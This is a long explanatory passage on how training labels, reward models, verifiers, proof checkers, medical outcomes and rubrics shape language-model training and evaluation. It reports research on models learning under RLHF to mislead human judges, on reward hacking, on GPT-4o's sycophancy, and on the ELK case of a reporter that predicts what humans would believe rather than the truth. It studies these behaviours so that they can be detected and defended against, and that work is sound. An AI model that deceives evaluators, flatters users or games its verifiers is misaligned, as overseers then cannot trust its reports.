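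Wen and colleagues also trained models for correctness, rewarding the right answer or a program that passed every test. Accuracy rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. Wrong outputs were much less persuasive than in the main experiment. The models in that experiment therefore probably learned to mislead because they were rewarded for approval, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

### What the reading models could not see

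Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the models trained on the reading task had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training was given only the start of the passage, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to find the answer for about 86–88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Without the passage, the reward model couldn't penalise this, but it could still reward an argument that sounded good.

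They then reran the Chatbot Arena setup, but gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and added step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50% as the reward rose. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores better without doing the task better.

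Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up test doesn't support this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must have mattered too. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. The programming setup had milder problems of the same kind. Roughly 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

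The original team replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. They wrote that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. The critics object that the paper mentions neither choice, but a table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage. The table doesn't say that the other model's passages were cut. The reply doesn't quite match the experiment, because the human judges had the passage.

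The human result still holds. People who could look things up in the passage accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. The experiment shows that this can happen when the source of the reward can't check the facts, but it is poor evidence of how often it happens when a developer gives the models the information they need.

### Agreeing with the user

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, though some use the word only for agreeing with a user's false belief. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

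OpenAI gives users' ratings a large role in its account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither document gives any measurements, and the update combined several changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

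The same kind of evidence misled OpenAI again when it checked the update. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. If users' approval had helped cause the problem, further approval couldn't show that the problem was absent. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over behaviour problems even when such trials look good.

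Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out mathematically how a slight preference for agreement can grow during training. In an idealised form of RLHF, the trained model gives each reply the probability

P(reply after training) ∝ P(reply before training) × e^(*β* × score)

where the score comes from the reward model and *β* measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Agreement with false beliefs becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have the higher average value of e^(*β* × score).

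Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees with it 20% of the time. If 55% of annotators prefer an agreeing reply to a correction, the Bradley-Terry model scores agreement higher by log(55 ÷ 45), or about 0.2 points. If all agreeing replies share one score and all corrections share another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2*β*). Agreement rises to only 23% when *β* is 1, but to 41% when *β* is 5 and 65% when *β* is 10. A model that never agreed with the false belief would be unaffected, because this kind of training can only make existing replies more or less common.

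Real reward models give varying scores among replies that agree with a user's mistake and among replies that correct it. When training optimizes strongly for the score, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can matter more than the average. Shapira and colleagues therefore measured how public reward models score agreement. They took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken suggestion or had the user object, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

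They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of replies grew, the chosen replies agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and less often on the others. This is unsurprising because the researchers used the same kind of score to group the prompts and to choose the replies, although the scores used for grouping came from a different model's replies. Still, the result shows that one reward model can reduce sycophancy on some questions while increasing it on others, and an overall average could hide the increase.

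The experiment used no new human judgements, so it doesn't show why the reward models favour agreement. An annotator may like a supportive tone or share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared beliefs matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as with the thumbs-up button. If so, asking someone else to rate the replies would help, but they haven't tested this.

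They also propose remedying this by subtracting a penalty from the score of replies that agree with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps such agreement from becoming more common than it was before training. In the example, the penalty is 0.2 points, and agreement stays at 20%. But a developer can apply the penalty only after working out which of the users' beliefs are false, and the annotators' choices don't supply that information.

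### Reporting the truth or predicting the annotator

Even if every label is correct, the labels alone don't show what a model has learned from them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defences and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. A system that correctly predicts the video must in some sense have taken the tampering into account, even though nobody can see it in the video.

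The developers want to ask the system whether the diamond is really there. They train an extra part, the reporter, to answer such questions, using labels from people who watched the videos. Christiano and colleagues call the reporter a direct translator if it learns to translate the system's internal information into plain language, and a human simulator if it learns to predict what a person would conclude from the video. A human simulator will report that the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool a person into thinking so.

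Suppose there are 1,000 labelled videos, and the direct translator always knows the truth.

| Labels | Matched by the direct translator | Matched by the human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 wrong, and nobody has noticed | 980 | 1,000 |
| The same labels after someone corrects the 20 errors | 1,000 | 980 |

If annotators judge every video correctly, training can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, and adding thousands more easy videos makes no difference. Unnoticed mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. Labels favour the direct translator only when a video would fool annotators but the developers know the truth from another source, for example because they staged a theft themselves.

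Correcting the labels may still not be enough to train a truthful reporter. A person who stages a theft knows what happened and can label the video correctly even when it would fool other people. But a reporter could match those labels by predicting what a very thorough person would conclude after checking for every trick that people know. It would fail only on tricks that no human understands. Giving the annotators AI assistants that teach them new science would rule out this reporter too, but not one that predicts what people with the same assistants would conclude. Christiano and colleagues argue that the assistants might need far more computation than the original system to work out everything it has learned, so the system could always have learned some things that the annotators can't label correctly.

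This worst-case argument doesn't show that real models become human simulators. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating existing knowledge is the most natural thing for a reporter to learn, but they still look for a method with no imaginable counterexample. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for instance with changes in what the system has worked out. The counterexample was a reporter that uses those changes only to choose randomly among stories that all fit the video.

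Some evidence suggests that language models contain usable knowledge that their answers don't always express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites research in which models could often estimate whether their own answers were right, and other work that found signs of truth and falsehood in models' internal activity. It proposes training a model on labels from judges of varying quality, each marked with the judge's quality, and then asking the model to behave as if an ideal judge were watching. Because none of the labels come from an ideal judge, the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly from the judges it was trained on.

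Wen and colleagues had less success detecting errors from a model's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than chance on the model they had trained themselves. The method may have missed signs in the model's activity that its programs were wrong, or such a small model may not have produced any.

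### Helping the judge

The most obvious remedy is to give judges more time, though Wen and colleagues didn't test longer limits. The correct answers in QuALITY came from people without a time limit, so readers with enough time can evidently solve its questions. But the programming judges spent a little longer on the trained model's programs and still made more errors. Extra time should help most when judges know what to look for. For example, a judge who suspects that a quotation is invented can search the passage for it. Time may help less with a faulty program, because a judge who has written four simple tests may not think of the fifth that would reveal the fault.

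Access to sources also seems promising, though a source helps only as far as the judge has time to use it. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy reached 72% with the full passages and stayed near 50% without them. Both the reward model and the model in training received the passage, so the gain isn't due to a better-informed judge alone. The judge in the rerun was also a model. Human judges in the original study had the passage throughout and still approved 65.1% and 70.2% of the wrong answers in the last column of the results.

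Another approach is to have a model write a critique of each output for the annotator to read. In the earlier example, training mostly hid errors, leaving 500 correct answers, 100 with visible errors and 400 with hidden ones. The table compares two hypothetical critics on these answers. The first exposes 60% of the hidden errors and persuades the annotator to reject 10% of the correct answers. The second exposes only 10% of the hidden errors and persuades her to reject 30% of the correct answers.

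| | Verdicts that are right | Likelihood ratio of approval |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 60% | 1.25 |
| Careful critic | 79% | 2.8 |
| Careless critic | 49% | 0.97 |

With the careless critic, the annotator does worse than she would alone, and her approval is almost worthless as evidence. A developer who counted only the errors each critic found would think both had helped. Developers therefore need to test critics on correct answers too, and count how many the annotator wrongly rejects.

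The reading experiment shows that a model's argument can harm judgement. After the model was trained on judgements of the same task, people given its argument for one of two answers had an error rate above 50%, the average for guessing. This happened even though a judge with the passage and an argument has more information than one with the passage alone.

In a debate, a second model argues for the other answer. Researchers hope that a false argument is harder to sustain when an opponent can point to the flaw, leaving the judge to decide only which side's objection holds up. Results on reading questions have been mixed. Among the studies that Wen and colleagues cite, Parrish and colleagues (2022) reported that a two-turn debate didn't help people with hard questions, while Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that debate did help. Even if debate helps on these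 questions, it may not help against a model that has learned to hide its errors. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had seldom tested critiques, debate and similar aids on subtle, misleading mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues argue that debate can fail in principle, even if both debaters are honest and as helpful as they can be. If the system relies on something that neither people nor their assistants can work out in the time available, no one in the debate will raise it. They still recommend using debate and similar methods as far as possible, collecting labels from people who might make different mistakes, and labeling a small set with extreme care. In practice, they would also train several reporters by different methods and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter reported tampering. A majority vote would be the wrong rule because most of the reporters might have learned to say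 what a person would believe.

Critics and debaters bring back the original problem if developers reward them for persuading the judge. A critic can then gain by raising plausible objections to correct answers, and a debater by choosing arguments that the judge can't check. Developers can avoid this by rewarding a critic only for finding real errors, but then they need a source of correct answers other than the judge. They also need that source to find out whether the help worked. They have to measure the judge's error rates again on the trained model's outputs, because rates measured before training describe a different set of mistakes.

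## Tying labels to tests, outcomes and written criteria

To test whether critics or debates help a judge, a developer needs correct answers that don't come from the judge. Asking more annotators may not supply them, because annotators can share mistakes. The developer can instead tie each label to something other than agreement, such as a proof checker's result or what later happened to a patient. The table lists five such standards, ordered roughly by how much human judgement each still needs, from least to most.

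| Standard | What a pass certifies | What it leaves out | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what people intended | Mathematics, logic, some software |
| Tests and answer matching | The output passed these tests or matched this answer | The reasoning, and any case without a test | Maths problems with a final answer, code, games |
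| Later outcome | The recorded event happened, or nobody recorded it in time | Cases that nobody followed up | Medicine, forecasting |
| Answers tested on other experts | Other experts reached the same answer on their own | Mistakes that experts share | Exam-style questions in established fields |
| Written criteria | A grader thought the output met the criteria | Everything the criteria don't mention | Almost any task people can describe |

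### Formal proof

A proof checker is a program that checks a mathematical proof when the theorem and proof are written in a formal language. It accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Unless the checker has a bug, a model can't win approval with a proof that sounds convincing but contains an error a tired reader might miss.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a formal language with its own checker. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors, and a day later it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error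 had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised fourteen more, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims.

Proof checkers are good at catching sign errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, and is mainly worried about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a Lean proof. Readers therefore can't assume the 42% holds for any particular branch of mathematics, and have to look up each result.

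Even a checked proof establishes only the statement that someone typed in. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the person translating this for the checker forgets "greater than 2", the checker will accept a one-line disproof, since 2 isn't the sum of two primes, but the real conjecture will still be unresolved.

Such errors are common enough to matter. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, whose contributors have so far fixed 291 mistranslations. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven differed slightly but were at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only the weaker statements could have let a solver claim more than it had shown.

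### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

A model can also prove the right statement with a different proof from the one it was asked to translate. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a school-level example. The claim is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The paper's deliberately wrong proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to put this proof into Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted the new proof, but the original was still wrong.

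The same thing has happened in research. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) started from a proof that ChatGPT drafted and another AI system, Aristotle, turned into Lean. The mathematicians noticed a gap in the draft only afterwards, and were puzzled because the formal proof had passed Lean's check. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

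OpenAI's most famous proof has a related problem. In September 2026 the company announced a proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with its Lean version and found that they differ. At one point the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and so proves less. Elsewhere both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

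This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but it matters a good deal to a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper, or to a developer who wants labels for written proofs. Suppose the developer labels a written proof "correct" whenever a model can turn it into Lean code that passes. The wrong proof about the cubic would get that label, because passing code is evidence about the theorem, not about the written argument the developer wanted to label. A model trained on such labels would learn to accept faulty factorisations.

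A valid proof may also be unoriginal or unreadable. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, came with Lean proofs of all ten results. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts "AI slop". Lean doesn't check for either problem, so people still have to judge originality and readability.

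### Tests and answer matching

Most problems don't come with a formal statement, but many have an answer that a simpler program can check. A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output without asking an annotator about that output. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on a verifier's verdicts in place of a reward model's scores. A common version works like this:

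1. The developer collects questions with reference answers, or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several responses to one question, say eight.
3. The verifier finds the final answer in each response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. (For a program, it runs the tests.) A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.
4. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
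5. It makes the responses that beat the average more probable and the others less so, then moves on to the next question.

The comparison in step 4 often uses the formula

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If two of the eight responses are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore describes the main difficulty of RLVR as finding rare successes, whereas RLHF has to estimate people's preferences from noisy choices.

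The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without first showing the model worked solutions, and used rules that rewarded correct answers and a fixed format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. By September 2026, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) had called RLVR the dominant way to train models in mathematical reasoning after their initial training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, says that RLVR underlies most open reasoning models and is spreading to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where the verifier is usually another language model with a list of criteria.

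A match with the reference answer is very little evidence of how the model reached its answer, since two arithmetic errors can cancel out. Labeling such an answer "correct" is accurate if the developer wants right answers, but a false positive if the developer wants sound reasoning. Tests of programs have a similar limit because they cover only the inputs that someone thought of. In the experiment with timed judges, one faulty program passed all four of a judge's tests.

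*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the "absence of reward model error" as the key advantage of RLVR, and says it can fail only if a model finds wrong solutions that pass the verifier. That exception is large, since the same failure made human approval misleading in the earlier example of hidden errors. Gupta and Joshi point out that training amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including its mistakes.

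RLVR doesn't eliminate human labels either. A reference answer is usually a label that someone wrote earlier, and the verifier reuses it for every response to that question. If a model writes eight responses to each of 1,000 questions, a developer needs 1,000 reference answers instead of 8,000 judgements. Some reference answers and tests will contain errors, and one bad reference answer can cause the verifier to misjudge every response to its question.

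### Waiting to see what happened

In medicine, the strongest alternative to an expert's reading is often a later test or outcome. A radiologist's reading of a mammogram is an opinion, which can be checked with a biopsy of the suspicious spot. If the scan looks clear, two or three years of follow-up can show whether the woman developed cancer. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek, Godbole and colleagues, 2020) used both kinds of evidence, counting a British case as positive if a biopsy confirmed cancer within 39 months of the scan.

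A biopsy label still depends on expert judgement, since a pathologist has to interpret the tissue. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton, Carney and colleagues (2015) compared individual pathologists' readings with an expert panel's. The readings matched the panel's for 96% of invasive cancers but only 48% of cases of atypia, in which the cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous. A biopsy label is therefore much better evidence for some diagnoses than for others.

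The larger problem is that doctors choose whom to biopsy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. Doctors biopsy the 150 whose scans look most suspicious and find 80 cancers, which leaves 20 among the other 850 patients. The developer has to decide how to handle those 850 patients, who have no biopsy results.

| Treatment of patients without a biopsy | Share of labels that say "cancer" | What goes wrong |
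|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 53% | The model never sees a cancer that looks harmless |
| Label them healthy | 8% | 20 cancers have the label "healthy" |
| Follow them for three years, which reveals 15 of the 20 | 9.5% | 5 cancers still have the label "healthy", and the labels arrive three years late |

Labelling the 850 patients healthy completes the dataset, but 20 of those labels are wrong, and the errors aren't random. They fall on the patients whose cancers the doctors overlooked, so a model trained on these labels learns to overlook the same cancers. A perfect model tested on them would appear to raise 20 false alarms. The dataset would include the doctors' oversights as correct answers, even though every "cancer" label in it came from a biopsy.

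Waiting longer reveals more of the missed cancers, but it also picks up new ones that developed after the scan. Some patients also move away or die of something else. A developer can learn how serious the gap is by checking a random sample of apparently healthy patients more thoroughly, perhaps with a better scan, since nobody would biopsy them all. Comparing doctors who order many biopsies with doctors who order few can also help.

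### When outcomes and experts disagree

In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler, Leskovec and colleagues (2021) trained a model on an outcome, the knee pain patients reported, instead of an expert's label. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a standard scale. Black patients in the study reported more knee pain than other patients, and the radiologists' grades explained only 9% of the difference. The model's predictions of each patient's pain, made from the same X-rays, explained 43% of it.

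So the X-rays contained information about pain that the standard grades left out. A model trained to imitate the radiologists would have left it out too, and would still have scored well against their labels. The radiologists may still have graded well, because they were using a scale to rate how damaged the joint looked, while the patients reported how much it hurt. The result also doesn't show which features of the X-ray go with pain, or that treating them would help.

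In *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, an interview study of researchers who build medical AI, Högberg (2025) draws on the philosopher Annemarie Mol to make a similar point about disease in general. The same disease can be a patient's pain when walking, a general practitioner's findings, a radiologist's interpretation of images or what a pathologist sees in the veins. A developer who calls a label an "outcome" still has to decide which of these to predict. The patient's own report is hard to improve on for deciding who needs pain relief, although it is as much a human label as the radiologist's interpretation.

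### Forecasts that have come due

Outcomes can also serve as labels for predictions about the world. A question such as "Will the central bank cut rates by June?" gets its label in June. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on such questions from prediction markets.

A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been excellent. Developers therefore use a penalty that rewards honest probabilities on average, such as the Brier score:

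penalty = (*p* − outcome)²

where *p* is the forecast and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance is 70%. A forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and an overconfident forecast of 90% has one of 0.25. No other forecast does better than 70%, so over many questions the model gains by reporting the true chance, although nobody ever has to label an event "70% likely".

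Someone still has to write each question and decide how it resolves, and people may disagree about the answer to a question like "Will the talks succeed?" even after the talks end. Developers also can't train on questions that won't resolve until 2040. They can use old questions, but only if the outcomes weren't in the model's earlier training data. So the labels come mostly from recent events that are quick to resolve and easy to define, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to slow or vague ones.

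### Expert answers tested on other experts

Some questions have a factual answer that no proof, test or outcome can easily reveal. Rein, Hou, Stickland and colleagues (2023) addressed this with *GPQA*, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist wrote each question, with four options and an explanation of the right one. A second specialist in the same field answered it and suggested improvements, the writer revised it, and a third specialist answered the revised version. Then three experts in other fields tried to answer it, with unrestricted access to the web but no AI assistants.

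| People who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Specialists in the field | 65% |
| The same specialists, not counting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards | 74% |
| Skilled people from other fields, who spent over 30 minutes per question on average | 34% |

Guessing would score 25%, so half an hour of searching helped the outsiders very little. The specialists' result is harder to interpret. When a specialist disagreed with the writer, the writer may have been wrong, the question may have been ambiguous, or the specialist may have made a mistake. The researchers therefore asked the specialists to read the writer's explanation and say whether the mistake was their own. A specialist who has just read a confident explanation may be too ready to agree with it, so the 74% could be slightly too high.

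A second expert's agreement with a question's writer is weaker evidence that the answer is right when experts often pick the same wrong answer. Suppose the writer is right about 90% of the questions, and the second expert picks the writer's answer 75% of the time when it is right and 15% of the time when it is wrong. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the chance that the answer is right from 90% to 98%. A popular misconception in the field may lead experts to pick the writer's wrong answer more often. If they pick it 50% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5 and a match raises the chance only to 93%.

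The designers wanted hard questions for studying how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The outsiders' failure on a question is evidence that it is hard, but not that its recorded answer is right. If anything, it's a mild warning sign, because people who reason correctly will also "fail" a question whose recorded answer is wrong. A dataset that kept only the questions outsiders missed would therefore accumulate wrong answers, unless it also required specialists to get the questions right. Diamond, the strictest version of GPQA, applies both requirements. Specialists' scores on Diamond are therefore partly a product of the selection, so they aren't a neutral measure of how well experts do.

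This method takes time from several experts for every question. It also needs questions with a definite answer, in a field where experts mostly agree about who is an expert.

### Written criteria

Many useful replies can't be reduced to one right answer. A good reply to someone asking a chatbot about chest pain, for example, does several things at once. *HealthBench* (Arora et al., OpenAI, 2025) therefore grades replies with rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, which 262 physicians helped write.

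An invented example shows how the scoring works.

| Criterion | Points | Did the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 10 | Yes |
| Explains why waiting is dangerous | 4 | Yes |
| Asks whether the user is short of breath | 3 | No |
| Says that the pain is probably harmless | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 points out of a possible 17, or 35%. A language model grades the reply one criterion at a time, deciding only whether the reply meets each one. The physicians' judgement goes mainly into the criteria and their weights.

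That job is narrower, but it still takes judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. If every criterion had one right verdict, and two equally careful physicians made their mistakes independently, that rate of disagreement would mean each was wrong about 13% of the time. The real figure could be higher if physicians share mistakes, or much lower if many criteria have more than one defensible reading. OpenAI reported that its grading model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This is reassuring about the model, but it also means that nobody has a much better standard to check it against.

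Developers now use such lists for training too. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues had a language model check each reply against a list written for that prompt, and used the result as the reward. They got better results on HealthBench than by asking a model for one overall rating. The method is appealing partly because a developer can see which criterion a reply failed. But Gupta and Joshi note that rubric rewards can go wrong if the criteria are badly chosen or the grader misapplies them. Unless the list subtracts points for padding, a chatbot might learn to score well by mentioning every possible warning, which would make its replies tiresome to read.

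Published rules for a model's behaviour work like a rubric for all its conversations. OpenAI has published its *Model Spec* since 2024, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues had a model choose which of two replies better fitted a written principle, then trained a reward model on these choices. Such a label is prescriptive, so it is evidence that a reply follows the rules but not that the rules are good.

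Graders have to use a lot of judgment when they apply general rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote scenarios that set two values against each other and asked three leading models whether replies complied with a published specification. The models agreed only moderately with each other. Everyday requests would probably produce more agreement, since the researchers were looking for conflicts. But a developer can't assume that all graders interpret "complies with the spec" the same way, and should measure agreement on the hard cases before using the label.

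### Whether a test only moves the judgement

Högberg and colleagues argue that people construct every ground truth, so they would not accept that any of these standards escapes human judgement. They point out that even with direct measurement, someone chooses the instrument, where to put it and how often to read it. All the standards in this section depend on similar choices. A mathematician chose the formal statement, a programmer chose the tests, and a committee may have chosen 39 months of follow-up.

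A proof checker is still stronger evidence than a vote among annotators. When annotators vote on an item, each makes a fresh judgement, and usually only the label is kept. The person who writes a test makes the judgement once, and if the test is public, other people can read it, object to it and correct it before anyone relies on it.

*Formal Conjectures* reports, for example, that OpenAI's Lean version of the Navier-Stokes proof used the statement already in its public collection, changing only technical details such as notation. OpenAI therefore couldn't have tailored the statement to its proof. Anyone who doubts that the statement captures the original problem can compare the two, which takes much less work than checking the proof. Public scrutiny can also improve the question. Repeated attempts to formalise Paul Erdős's problem 978 showed that the original wording lacked several necessary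 conditions, and the wording has since changed.

The reply holds only to the extent that the choices are public. Högberg and colleagues cite a study of a public MRI dataset whose creators had processed the images without documenting it, so others could not object to that choice. The processing made the task artificially easy, and the model's performance dropped by 47% when researchers applied it to newly collected scans. Companies also keep many of their tests secret, sometimes with good reason, since models would otherwise learn the answers. Outsiders then have to trust the tests much as they would trust an unknown panel.

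Making a judgement once and reusing it also has a drawback. An error in a test recurs every time the test is used, unlike a careless annotator's occasional mistakes, and training can exploit it. With 1,000 reference answers and eight responses to each question, 50 wrong answers affect 400 verdicts. These errors are easier to fix, though, since correcting the 50 answers corrects all 400 verdicts. A reused judgement therefore deserves far more care than a single label. This argument applies least to written criteria, because a grader still has to judge every response.

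### Training shifts towards what can be checked

A verifier gives no reward for anything it doesn't check. Suppose a model writes two correct solutions to a problem, one clear and one barely readable. Both match the reference answer, so both earn a reward of 1 and training reinforces them equally. Training doesn't directly reward worse writing, but the writing can still get worse if that happens to go with more correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that checkable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

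Models can become less honest about uncertainty in the same way. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such scoring encourages models to guess. Deducting 1 point for a wrong answer would help, because guessing would then raise the expected score only when the model had a better than even chance of being right.

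Tying labels to tests, outcomes or written criteria also affects which questions developers choose. A developer with a limited budget will tend to prefer problems with numerical answers to essays, and diseases with a definite test to those that doctors diagnose from a conversation. Each label may then be stronger evidence than a crowd's vote, but the set covers less of what the developer wanted to teach. A model can improve greatly on such a set without getting better at skills the set leaves out, such as comforting a frightened patient.

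Developers commonly respond by mixing the two kinds of label. DeepSeek's researchers used rules to reward reasoning in R1, but used reward models trained on preferences for general helpfulness and harmlessness. This is sensible, but a model's maths score based on reference answers is no evidence that its advice is sound.

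## Auditing the labels and the standard they are checked against

Reference answers and tests contain mistakes, just as annotators' labels do. A developer can estimate how many with an audit, which means rechecking some of the labels more carefully.

### How to audit a dataset

Suppose a company has 50,000 questions with reference answers and wants to know how many of the answers are wrong. It can proceed like this:

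1. Draw a random sample of the questions.
2. Have competent people answer them again, with more time and better sources than the first annotators had. These auditors shouldn't see the recorded answers.
3. Where a new answer differs from the recorded one, ask another expert to choose between them without revealing which is which.
4. Calculate the error rate and an interval around it.
5. Check whether the errors cluster, for instance in one subject or one annotator's work.
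6. Correct the answers, discard them, or publish the error rate with the dataset.

If the auditors check 200 questions and find 12 wrong answers, the estimated error rate is 6%, or 3,000 wrong answers in the whole dataset. A different 200 questions would probably give a different figure. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs from 3.5% to 10.2%, so the dataset plausibly contains between 1,700 and 5,100 wrong answers. The size of the dataset hardly affects the percentages, and a sample of 200 from five million questions would give the same interval. The company would need to check about 800 questions to halve the interval's width.

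Correcting the 12 wrong answers would leave nearly 3,000 other errors, so it helps to know where they are. Suppose one contractor wrote a quarter of the answers, and 9 of the 12 errors are among the 50 sampled answers from that contractor. The contractor's error rate is then about 18% (interval 10% to 31%), against 2% for everyone else (1% to 6%). Redoing the contractor's 12,500 answers would remove roughly three quarters of the errors. But a team that splits its sample in twenty ways will probably find an apparent cluster by chance, so it should check a fresh sample of the contractor's work before redoing all of it.

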